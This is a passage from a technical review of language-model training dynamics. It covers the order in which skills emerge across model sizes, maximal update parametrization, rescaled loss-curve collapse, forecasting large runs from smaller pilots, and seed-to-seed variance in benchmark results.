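The predictions of small and large models also change in a similar order. Michaelov and colleagues found the same three phases in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with the models relying first on word frequency and then increasingly on 5-grams. A combination of word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity to context fitted the predictions best when frequency had the most weight, with an R² of 0.86 to 0.98 depending on the model. The R² then fell sharply, most of all in the largest Pythia models, but stayed above 0.5 even there. Models of different sizes are therefore easiest to describe in the same way when they have learned little more than word frequencies, which is also when repeated runs of one size are most alike.

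Models of different sizes differ more later in training. Small models' predictions end up almost as closely correlated with 5-gram probabilities as those of large models, but they remain more strongly influenced by overall word frequency. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use longer contexts as effectively.

van der Wal and colleagues compared the development of linguistic information across the five PolyPythias sizes. They joined the trajectories of all seven probing tasks into one long series per size, correlated the series of each pair of sizes, and averaged the correlations:

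average r = tanh( mean of artanh(r) )

| Probe measure | Average correlation between sizes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 score) | 0.99 |
| Description length, relative to step 0 | 0.98 |
| Subspace angle between successive checkpoints | 0.94 |

These correlations overstate how closely the timing agrees. If parts of speech are easier to read out than sentiment in every model, that difference alone produces some correlation between the joined series, even if the curves rise at different times. Any two curves that rise once and then level off also correlate strongly, as with Trott's previous-token heads. The paper's formula includes each size paired with itself, for which r is 1 and artanh(r) is infinite, so the actual calculation must have treated those pairs differently.

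The two larger model sizes had final description lengths similar to those of the models below 100 million parameters on grammatical tasks, but 5 to 10 percentage points lower on tasks that involve meaning, such as named entities and sentiment.

### The order in which skills appear

The widest comparison of skills covers models from several developers. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that depend on them. They tested it with 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 combined. For example, turning "run" into "running" and changing letters to capitals are simple tasks, and turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines them.

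Liu and colleagues compared models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families. For each model, they recorded the first checkpoint that exceeded 80% accuracy on each task, ranked the tasks by how early this happened, and correlated the rankings between models. Over the 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. (The paper's text lists nine models, but its table of correlations has ten.) Copying came first, followed by simple operations on letters and finding facts in a passage. Translation and world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last skills to appear.

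Some tasks have only 20 questions, so a model could pass the threshold early by luck. With a true accuracy of 70%, it would score above 80% on 20 questions about 11% of the time. But the mean correlation was 0.79 when a model had to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row, so this kind of luck probably matters little.

Tasks that the models never learned are a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. If two models fail to learn the same half of the tasks and learn the other half in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is still 6/7, or 0.86. If they fail to learn the same quarter, it is 0.57. A high correlation can therefore mean that the models failed to learn the same tasks, even if they learned the rest in unrelated orders.

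The results with a different threshold are consistent with this concern. When Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed score with a fraction of each model's own best accuracy, the mean correlation fell to 0.53 for a fraction of one half and to 0.50 for a fraction of 0.8. A relative threshold puts most of the unlearned tasks back into the ranking, because a model nearly always reaches half of its own maximum. The researchers instead explain the drop by noting that a weak model whose best score is 10% passes a one-half threshold at 5%, long before it can be said to have the skill. Both explanations could be right, and computing the correlation only over tasks that both models learn would help separate them.

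In their table, the four models with 7 billion parameters, which come from two developers and were trained on different data, have an average correlation of 0.89 with one another. Pairs of different sizes within the OLMo-2 or Pythia family average 0.82. OLMo-2 1B correlates more closely with Pythia-1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo-2 13B (0.72). Size therefore seems to affect the ranking at least as much as training data does, although some of the effect of size may again come from small models failing on more tasks.

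In 54 of 76 cases, combinations came no earlier than their components, as expected. In 19 cases the combination came before one of its components, and in three it came before both. Those three all involved giving the first letter of a text. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, while the combinations use a single word, which may be easier.

These results concern a later part of training than the work on attention heads. The checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so everything Tigges and colleagues observed between 2 and 8 billion tokens would fall before the end of the first interval. The results also support the idea that models develop in the same order but not at the same time, since they reached the same skill after different numbers of tokens.

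### Predicting the curve of an untested task

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal activations show when it learned a task. They represented each task by a vector of average activations, v, and measured the similarity of two tasks as

K(i, j) = exp( −‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

where σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. They then left out one combined task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each point in training from the accuracy of the others:

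predicted accuracy at time t = k · (K + λI)⁻¹ · y_t

Here k lists the similarities between the missing task and the other tasks, K holds the similarities among those other tasks, y_t lists their accuracies at time t, and λ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Tasks whose vectors are more similar to the missing task's vector generally have more influence on the prediction.

The average R² over 26 combined tasks ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across nine models, and the average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. R² is a squared correlation, so it measures whether the predicted curve has the right shape but not the right height. When the researchers used only simple tasks for the predictions, R² for OLMo-2 13B rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but its average error grew from 10 points to 24. Across all nine models, using only simple tasks increased the error by an average of 13.5 points.

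Much of the method's accuracy may come from tasks closely related to the missing one. In one model, predictions for translating French into upper-case English had an R² of 0.99, but the other tasks included the same translation into lower case. The method cannot forecast a run's future, because it needs the other tasks' scores from the same point in training. It also requires some testing of the missing task, since the task's vector comes only from prompts that the model answers correctly. It could still reduce the amount of testing needed by filling in the earlier part of the curve for a task that researchers had tested only once.

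### How size shifts the timing

Within the Pythia family, larger models often develop somewhat earlier. Trott found that their previous-token heads start to form sooner and strengthen more steeply, and Michaelov and colleagues report that larger models generally enter the three prediction phases earlier. But in the two sizes of GPT-2 from the Mistral project, the larger model entered the phases later. That comparison used four seeds per size, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain the reversal.

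Even within Pythia, larger models learn faster only up to a certain size. Learning speed was about the same for all models above 70M on the pronoun task and for all models above 160M on the year task. On the name task, the models from 410M to 2.8B were fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned about as slowly as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the larger models can all learn only as fast as the necessary heads can form. This could explain why learning stops getting faster with size, but not why the largest models were slower on the name task.

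The learning rate may be the reason. Developers usually give larger models a lower peak learning rate to keep training stable, and EleutherAI did so for Pythia. The smaller updates could make a larger model learn a skill later, hiding an advantage of size. The result could also be due to chance, since each of the two largest models comes from a single run. Training several seeds of two sizes at the same learning rate, and again at the best rate for each size, would help distinguish these explanations.

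Small models also never learn some skills. The 70M model did not learn the name task in 300 billion tokens, although it learned simpler tasks. This result, too, comes from a single run. Other 70M seeds might succeed, because Baherwani and colleagues found that some seeds of small Pythia models learn to copy a string while others of the same size never do.

The smallest models can also lose skills. Benchmark accuracy declined late in training in every PolyPythias size except 410M, and the 70M model in Tigges and colleagues' study became worse at verb agreement near the end of training. None of the larger models in that study showed a marked decline on any of the four tasks. A small model can thus match a large one for the first several billion tokens and then develop quite differently.

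### Other data, batch sizes and architectures

Changing the training text seems to have little effect on when induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues trained some of their small models on a second dataset and saw the same abrupt change. The Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt used were trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, and their induction heads still appeared near step 1,000. Both comparisons involve large collections of mostly ordinary text, so they do not show what would happen with much more repetitive or varied data.

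Batch size matters far more. Under Aoyama and colleagues' rule, a run with batches of only 16 sequences can form induction heads after some 40 times fewer tokens than the Pythia models. The figure of 2 billion tokens is therefore specific to runs with large batches. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, slightly beyond the range of the fit, the rule gives

e^13.26 · 1,024^0.63 · 2,048^0.38 ≈ 820 million tokens

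or about step 390. This is earlier than the observed onset by a factor of about 2.5. The two studies may define the onset differently, and the small updates during Pythia's warm-up could also delay it.

Michaelov and colleagues found phases that come at different times in different model families, and batch size cannot explain the difference. The Pythia models have the larger batches, which should reduce the number of steps needed to reach each phase if nothing else changes, but they generally needed more steps. Some other part of the training recipe must have had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

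The learning-rate schedule could be that part. Olsson and colleagues checked that their window did not coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, or with the end of the warm-up. This rules out a sudden change in the schedule as the trigger, but not a delay caused by a slow warm-up.

Architecture can move the onset even when the data stay the same. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier token. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key at position j with the one before it:

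new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. A head can then find the token that followed an earlier "red" without help from a previous-token head in another layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier. The usual onset therefore depends partly on how long it takes to form two heads that work together.

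Models of different sizes in one family share this requirement, along with their training text, batch size and warm-up, which may be why their induction heads appear at such similar points. If Aoyama and colleagues' rule holds at every model size, quadrupling the batch size should cut the steps to onset by a factor of about 1.7 and raise the tokens to onset by a factor of about 2.4. Retraining part of the Pythia suite with a second batch size would show whether induction heads still appear at similar points across model sizes.

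## When loss curves of different sizes coincide

EleutherAI gave its larger Pythia models lower learning rates, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of smaller updates. One way around this is to adjust the initial weights and learning rates to the network's width, the number of units in each layer. The right adjustments make wide and narrow networks follow nearly the same path, at least early in training. If the amount of training data also grows with model size at the right rate, whole loss curves can coincide after a simple rescaling.

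### Scaling updates with width

In the usual scheme, called standard parametrization, a weight's initial variance is 1/n for a layer with n inputs, and every layer has the same learning rate. This keeps signals at a normal size before training but not after the first update. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) illustrates the problem with a tiny linear network that has n hidden units and computes

f(x) = (V · U) x

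where U lists the input weights, V lists the output weights, and the dot means multiplying them pairwise and adding up. The entries of U start with variance 1 and those of V with variance 1/n. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error but not on the width. The output becomes

f(x) = (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n, while V·V is about 1. Together these two terms change the output by about 257θx in a network with 256 hidden units and 8,193θx in one with 8,192.

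Dividing the whole network's learning rate by n would prevent this, but the input weights would then hardly move. In a wide transformer, the word embeddings would barely learn. Maximal update parametrization instead scales each kind of weight separately. In the example, the variance of V becomes 1/n², the learning rate for V is divided by n and the one for U is multiplied by n. The two terms are then θ U·U / n and θn V·V, each about θ at any width. The rules for a transformer trained with Adam are:

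| | Standard | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|
| Initial variance of output weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate of output and hidden weights | Same at all widths | Proportional to 1/n |
| Learning rate of embeddings and biases | Same at all widths | Same at all widths |
| Divisor of attention scores, for heads of width d | √d | d |

In a small image classifier, widening the layers from 256 to 8,192 units shifted the best learning rate about tenfold under standard parametrization but did not change it under maximal update parametrization. Under the latter, developers can therefore tune a narrow model and reuse its settings in a wide one. This is useful only because, as width grows, the best settings stop changing before the loss stops improving, and *Tensor Programs V* leaves open why they do. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research which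 found that the transfer works mainly early in training and lasts longer only if weight decay is adjusted.

### What agrees across widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, used this parametrization to train networks that differed only in width. Wide enough networks had nearly identical loss curves, but the width required depended on the task:

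| Task | Width needed | Training covered |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small pictures | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet, a harder picture collection | About 512 | Four passes, with augmented pictures |
| Wikitext-103, encyclopedia text | About 4,000 | One pass |

The networks' predictions on individual test items also became more similar as width increased. Their activation distributions and attention patterns were similar, and the maximum curvature of the loss changed in a similar way during training. On CIFAR-5m, even the small bumps that particular batches caused in the loss curves early in training recurred at different widths.

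The attention result does not apply directly to families such as Pythia. Vyas and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed and made each head wider, whereas larger Pythia models have more heads and more layers.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones at first and then fell behind, and the narrowest fell behind soonest. Part of the gap comes from variance between initializations, which is larger in narrow networks. Averaging many narrow networks removes this variance, but the average still did worse than one wide network, and this remaining bias was much larger than the variance. In a simplified model, Vyas and colleagues found that the bias arises because, for narrow networks, more of the task lies in patterns they learn slowly. Wide and narrow networks also agreed less when they trained for many passes over a small dataset.

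These comparisons hold training time fixed while width grows, but developers usually train larger models on more data. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results do not cover that case.

### Rescaling loss and compute

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, studied the case where size and training length grow together. They trained transformers with 10 million to 80 million weights to predict the pixels of small pictures or the text of chess games. For each size, they estimated the compute-optimal number of tokens, the amount at which no other model size would reach a lower loss with the same compute. They then rescaled each curve:

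ℓ(x) = ( L(x) − L₀ ) / ( L(1) − L₀ )

Here x is the share of the run completed, L(x) is the loss at that point, and L₀ is the irreducible loss, the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. Every rescaled curve ends at 1. Loss-curve collapse means the curves also coincide before the end.

Two hypothetical models both have an irreducible loss of 2.0. The small one has 10 million weights and trains on 200 million tokens, and the large one has four times as many of both.

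| Share of run | Small model's loss | Large model's loss | Rescaled loss of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 3.50 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.0 |

At 25%, for example, the small model has (3.50 − 2) / (3.00 − 2) = 1.5 and the large one has (2.75 − 2) / (2.50 − 2) = 1.5.

The losses in the table follow a common form of scaling law, in which t is the number of tokens, p is the number of weights, and constant factors are left out:

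L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

The middle term is the loss due to limited data, and the last is the loss due to limited size. With μ = ν = 0.5, quadrupling both t and p halves both terms, so the rescaled curve stays the same. In general, the curves coincide if the two terms keep a fixed ratio at the end of training. Compute-optimal training guarantees this, because minimising the loss for a fixed product of t and p gives

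μ t^(−μ) = ν p^(−ν)

If the large model instead trained on 16 times as many tokens as the small one, its loss would be 2.5 a quarter of the way through training and 2.375 at the end. Its rescaled loss at the quarter mark would then be 0.5 / 0.375, or 1.33, instead of 1.5.

Training every model for half its optimal length, or for three times that length, also keeps the ratio fixed. Collapse is therefore evidence that the amount of training data grows with model size at the right rate, but not that each model gets the right amount.

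A falling learning rate bends the curves away from this simple form, but they still coincide. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model of training in which random batches add loss in proportion to the learning rate and the noise in the gradients. They found that the ratio of this noise to the reducible loss L − L₀ depends on how much of the run is complete and hardly at all on model size. A given schedule therefore bends the curves of all sizes in the same way.

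Rescaled loss curves stop coinciding when models are scaled poorly. In fully connected networks on an artificial task, Qiu and colleagues replaced maximal update parametrization with one learning rate for all widths. The curves then separated, even among small networks with nearly identical final losses. The chess models' curves also separated when the training data grew slightly too fast with model size. When the researchers varied depth instead of width, a small shift remained between the curves, which they could not explain.

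### Gaps smaller than the spread between seeds

To judge how closely the curves coincide, Qiu and colleagues compared two quantities:

Δ(x) = standard deviation of ℓ(x) over sizes and seeds / mean of ℓ(x)

σ(x) = standard deviation of L(x) − L₀ over seeds of one size / mean of L(x) − L₀

With a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ. When the learning rate decayed to zero, Δ stayed below σ for up to the last half of training, a result called supercollapse. Supercollapse occurred whether the seed changed only the initialization or also the data order.

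This is possible because each curve is divided by its own final value, which cancels deviations that last until the end of the run. If one seed's reducible loss is 2% above average at 80% of the run and 1.9% above average at the end, its rescaled curve is only about 0.1% too high at the 80% mark. More of the deviation cancels when the learning rate is low, because the run picks up little new noise before it ends.

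Supercollapse supports the conclusion that, after rescaling, size adds little to the variation that seeds already cause. It does not show that two sizes are more alike than two seeds. Δ is calculated after dividing by the final loss, so it is always zero at the end, but σ has no such correction. If the seeds of each size were rescaled in the same way, the variance over all sizes and seeds would be at least as large as the average variance among seeds, because it includes that variance.

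### Language-model families and a faulty run

Qiu and colleagues used small models and no weight decay. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested more realistic language models at the chip company Cerebras, with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that the curves coincide if three things are the same at every size: the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the timescale of the AdamW optimizer,

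τ = B / (ηλD)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of tokens. AdamW's weights are in effect a running average of recent updates, and τ is the share of the run that this average covers. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it covers about 10,000 steps, so τ is 0.2 in a run of 50,000 steps. A small τ lets a run forget its starting weights quickly but averages away less noise.

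The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not coincide, because these models differ in both tokens per parameter and τ. Bergsma and colleagues trained their own family, Celerity, in five sizes starting at 300 million parameters. At 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual compute-optimal ratio, the curves coincided closely. At 20, the curves differed slightly early in training, which they attribute to warm-ups taking up different shares of training. At 234, the larger models' curves diverged late in training, when their loss on training text fell more than expected but their loss on other text did not.

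They divided each curve by its final loss without first subtracting the irreducible loss, because this aligned their curves best. This also makes the test more lenient. If two thirds of the loss is irreducible, a 3% gap in the reducible part appears as a 1% gap.

The shared curve helped the researchers find a fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run. The run's smoothed training loss rose visibly only after 90% of training, but comparison with the 500-million-parameter model showed that it had begun to drift near 60%, about 126 billion tokens earlier. The drift began when the run restarted on a different allocation of computing hardware. The researchers tested other batch sizes against the reference curve and traced the drift to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. The error appeared only when the hardware processed the batch in pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed it and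 restarted from a point before the drift, the new run followed the reference curve.

Unlike a loss spike, a slow drift like this is hard to see without something to compare it with. But in the published case, the comparison mainly helped date a fault afterwards, since the original run continued past 90% of training. Live monitoring also requires a guess at the final loss. Bergsma and colleagues chose the value that best aligned the run with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training, so a fault that began before or during that period could distort the alignment and become harder to see.

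They also used the shared curves to stop tuning runs early. When they compared weight-decay settings for a 3.3-billion-parameter model, they could pick a nearly optimal one from predicted final losses after 10% of training. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this took 30% of training, and choosing the run with the lowest loss at that point did not work.

Newer papers report collapse in other settings. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that runs of a single size with different schedules have nearly the same loss curve if their effective learning rates match, including at 1 billion parameters. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) found collapse in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. They trained three sizes, from 60 million to 250 million parameters, with four seeds each and a constant learning rate.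 Δ stayed at or below σ after the first 15% of training.

The Abra result is weaker than it looks. The training loss varies greatly from batch to batch, which could hide real differences between sizes. One of the three sizes is the 60-million-parameter model, which the researchers excluded from their scaling law as an outlier. They also infer from the collapse that the family is at or near compute-optimal, but Celerity's curves collapse closely at 80 tokens per parameter, so collapse alone does not establish this.

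### Skills and structures beneath a shared curve

Models at the same point on a rescaled curve have different actual losses. In the invented example, the small model reaches a loss of 3.5 after 25% of its run and the large one after 4%. A skill that appears at that loss would therefore appear at different points on the shared curve for the two models.

There is good evidence that many skills follow the actual loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compared models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that those with equal loss performed alike on 12 tasks. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* reports that perplexity predicts how well models learn from examples in the prompt on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size.

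Structures that form after a fixed number of tokens would not line up either. In the invented example, 50 million tokens is 25% of the small run and about 6% of the large one. Induction heads in the Pythia models form at similar token counts, so in compute-optimal runs with the same batch size they would form at very different fractions of training. Their formation leaves a bump in the loss, which should briefly separate the rescaled curves. The bump is easy to miss because it is short and often comes early, when warm-ups also disturb the curves. Bergsma and colleagues smoothed noisy curves over 100 steps and left out the first 20% of training when measuring how well they could predict a curve's shape.

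Many changes are too small to show in the average loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split changes in the loss into contributions from different directions in weight space, then grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In arithmetic and English text, they found groups that improved suddenly while the overall curve stayed smooth. A toy model in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) behaves the same way. When each feature has its own dimension, the network learns the features one after another, and the rare ones remain unlearned for a long time.

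Internal changes can also follow different timing from the loss. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked six model sizes from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. One change in the attention weights began at step 20,000 in the 70M model, step 71,000 in the 160M model and step 25,000 in the 410M model, and never lasted in the largest model. Another internal measure reversed direction at about the time the loss reached its minimum in two of the smaller models, but in a larger model it reversed without any such minimum. These models were not trained to make their loss curves coincide, so the results show only that the loss is an unreliable guide to the timing of internal changes.

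The Abra models provide a more direct reason for doubt. For all but the smallest compute budgets tested, their loss for a given amount of compute is lowest at about 200 image tokens per parameter. But for two common measures of picture quality, the best amount of data grows much faster than model size. Probes that recognise objects from the models' activations do best with far less data per parameter, though the best ratio rises with compute. If Qiu and colleagues' explanation also applies to these measures, the curves for each measure would coincide only when data grow at the rate that is optimal for that measure. The picture-quality and recognition curves would then not coincide in a family of models whose loss curves do.

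## Predicting a single large run from smaller runs

Companies usually train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, only once at full size. They therefore see one draw from a distribution of possible runs, and they can't afford the repeats that would show how wide that distribution is. Instead, they use smaller or shorter pilot runs to predict the large one. If training data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so 1% of the large run's compute is enough to train one model a tenth as large or 100 models a hundredth as large.

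Developers may want to predict the final loss, benchmark scores, the order and timing of stages, or whether a particular structure or failure will appear. Pilot runs predict some of these better than others.

### Final loss

The best-known forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the company's 2023 technical report, it fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. It had the form

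L(C) = a · C^(−b) + ε

where C is compute, ε is the irreducible loss, and a and b are fitted constants. This was an impressive result, but one success, reported by the company that made the forecast, doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined when very small language models follow such a law. They fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how many combinations of learning rate and other settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no regular trend, and with 64 they saw a clear but imprecise one. The law predicted the larger models accurately only when they tried 256. Small models are harder to tune, and a badly tuned one has a loss above the curve, which distorts the forecast. About 8% of randomly chosen settings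 brought the smallest models within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million parameters.

Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in well-tuned pilots. These two invented curves almost coincide over the range of the pilots:

| Compute, relative to the smallest pilot | Loss = 2.5 · C^(−0.1) + 1.5 | Loss = 2 · C^(−0.134) + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
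| 100 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 2.31 |

The gap at the middle pilot is about 0.02 nats, only about twice the standard deviation that Kim and colleagues measured between seeds. At ten thousand times the compute of the largest pilot, the gap is nearly 0.2 nats.

Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real models. Laws fitted to independent samples of runs gave similar predictions near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Assumptions about the irreducible loss can change which design appears better. The researchers compared transformers with normalization layers (which rescale activations) before each block of computation and transformers with these layers after it. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the law predicted that placing the layers after would eventually do better, at sizes beyond those tested. When they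 fitted one irreducible loss for both designs, it predicted that placing them before would remain better. They preferred placing the layers before because it did better at the tested sizes and was easier to tune.

Developers can also correct a loss forecast during the large run by comparing the run's loss curve with a smaller model's rescaled curve, as Bergsma and colleagues did.

### Benchmark scores

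A common way to forecast a benchmark score is to predict the loss from compute and then the accuracy from the loss. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use an S-shaped curve for the second step, which is equivalent to

accuracy = A / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))) + B

Here L₀ is the loss at which accuracy changes fastest, k sets the steepness, B is the lowest accuracy and A is the range above it. Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted accuracy. With A = 0.75, B = 0.25, k = 10 and L₀ = 2.22, the two losses in the last row of the table above correspond to accuracies of about 78% and 47%.

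Some benchmarks do not follow a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). In the others, as the loss improved, performance fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. The text used to measure the loss could also change which training data looked better. On one question-answering task, models trained on a web collection called C4 looked worse than models trained on another collection with loss measured on C4, but better with loss measured on computer code.

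The 39% figure is for one set of models and tasks. BoolQ, for example, showed a clearer trend in the first set of models but no trend in a second set, because the second set's losses covered too narrow a range. Bimodal outcomes across seeds could also make a curve look irregular if it has only one run per size.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) argue that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because even if it is true, we can't use it to predict how a model will perform at a loss that no model has yet reached. But the claim is probably too strong for narrow abilities, since Zhao and colleagues found large differences in ability between runs with almost equal losses.

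### Choosing between datasets

Often developers don't need the score itself, only a decision about which of two datasets to use. Magnusson and colleagues tested how often small models lead to the right choice. They trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model with 1 billion parameters:

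decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs

Each large model's score was its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks over three complete runs. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right collection in about 80% of the 300 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Each of these smaller models used roughly 2% of a large model's compute.

For the same compute, eight methods of fitting scaling laws gave no better decisions than ranking the collections at a single model size. A fitted law can in principle predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow, which a single-size ranking cannot, but errors in the fits apparently cancelled this advantage.

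Even a perfect method would probably score below 100%, because the target ranking contains noise. The standard deviation between repeated 1-billion-parameter runs reached 2 points for some collections, so an average over three seeds can have a standard error of 1.2 points. Decision accuracy also weights every pair equally, so choosing a collection that is 0.1 points worse counts as much as choosing one that is 10 points worse.

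How well small models predict a large run also depends on the benchmark. They gave useful rankings on ARC-Easy with very little compute, but hardly any useful rankings on BoolQ. Scoring small models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer raised decision accuracy from little better than chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks, but didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

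### Noise in the scores

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) use the signal-to-noise ratio to identify benchmarks that support reliable decisions. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models, and noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. With noise of 0.5 points, the ratio is about 20 if models score from 30% to 40%, but about 4 if they score from 30% to 32%. Across benchmarks, the ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy on the *DataDecide* models, while signal or noise alone explained little.

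Measuring noise from the checkpoints of a single run avoids the need for repeated runs. To test this method, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in initialization and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order). This is good evidence that checkpoints can be used to identify noisy benchmarks, but they are not equivalent to new seeds, because the last checkpoints of a run share nearly all of its history. If one seed settles 3 points below the others, its last checkpoints can all have similar scores, so comparing them would not show the gap.

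Noise in the large run's scores also limits the measured accuracy of any forecast. If the run's score varies between late checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point, a forecast that predicts the mean score exactly will still miss the last checkpoint's score by about 0.8 points on average. In forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks, noise in those scores accounted for 43% of the variation in forecast error.

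The ten 7-billion-parameter runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention come from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), which uses the spread between seeds as a bar for comparing datasets. A new dataset should improve the score by more than a change of seed does. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, 95% of the differences between two runs on the same data are smaller than

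1.96 · √2 · σ ≈ 2.8σ

If σ is 2 points, the highest value in the *DataDecide* runs, a comparison of two single runs would need a gap of about 5.5 points. With three seeds per dataset, the required gap would fall to 3.2 points.

### The same method with different seeds

Two 2026 studies of pre-pretraining found very different amounts of variation between seeds. In this method, a model trains briefly on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, before it trains on ordinary text. Michael Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that the method reduced the amount of text a 1-billion-parameter model needed by 33%, but that figure came from a single run.

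*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested pre-pretraining, which trains a model on an artificial language before a natural one, on models with 154 million parameters, not counting embeddings. It used three seeds in each of 48 setups, which combined six natural languages, four artificial languages and two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens). Pre-pretraining helped all three runs in 20 setups, hurt all three in 6, and had mixed results in the other 22. If it had no effect and each result were a coin toss, about 36 setups would have mixed results and only 6 would show three gains, so it probably helps on average. But a developer with one run per setup could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a particular language.

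The study's measure may exaggerate differences between seeds. It counts how many fewer training tokens a pre-pretrained model needs to match the final loss of a model without pre-pretraining. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to many tokens. For example, if the loss falls by 0.1 nats over the last half of one of the study's 655-million-token runs, a difference of 0.01 nats between seeds changes the measure by about 33 million tokens, or 5% of the run.

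*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) found a much steadier gain in models with 3 billion parameters. It compared models with and without pre-pretraining under three seeds, averaging each score over six checkpoints from the second half of training. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Seed | Average of ten benchmarks | BLiMP grammar test |
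|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

So the same models show a repeatable effect on one measure but no clear effect on another. Without pre-pretraining, the three seeds differed by up to 1.6 points on BLiMP, but by only 0.5 points on the benchmark average.

The researchers repeated this configuration partly because its first run had shown the largest gain at that model size. Choosing a result because it is large tends to overstate the effect, but the two new seeds gave nearly the same gain, so it is probably real for this mixture of training text. A single pair of 3-billion-parameter runs with another mixture showed no gain.

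Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the stability to large batches, which reduce noise in the gradients. They used 32 times as many tokens per batch as Riazhskykh and colleagues, but they also used larger models, trained them on 32 times as much text, and averaged results over ten benchmarks. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot show that larger models are less sensitive to the seed.

The 3-billion-parameter models only partly predicted the results of a larger one. A 7-billion-parameter model still benefited at all four points where the researchers tested it, but the average gain was 0.6 points, compared with 1.3 in longer runs at 3 billion. The larger model also had a lower learning rate and fewer tokens per parameter, so its size may not explain the smaller gain.

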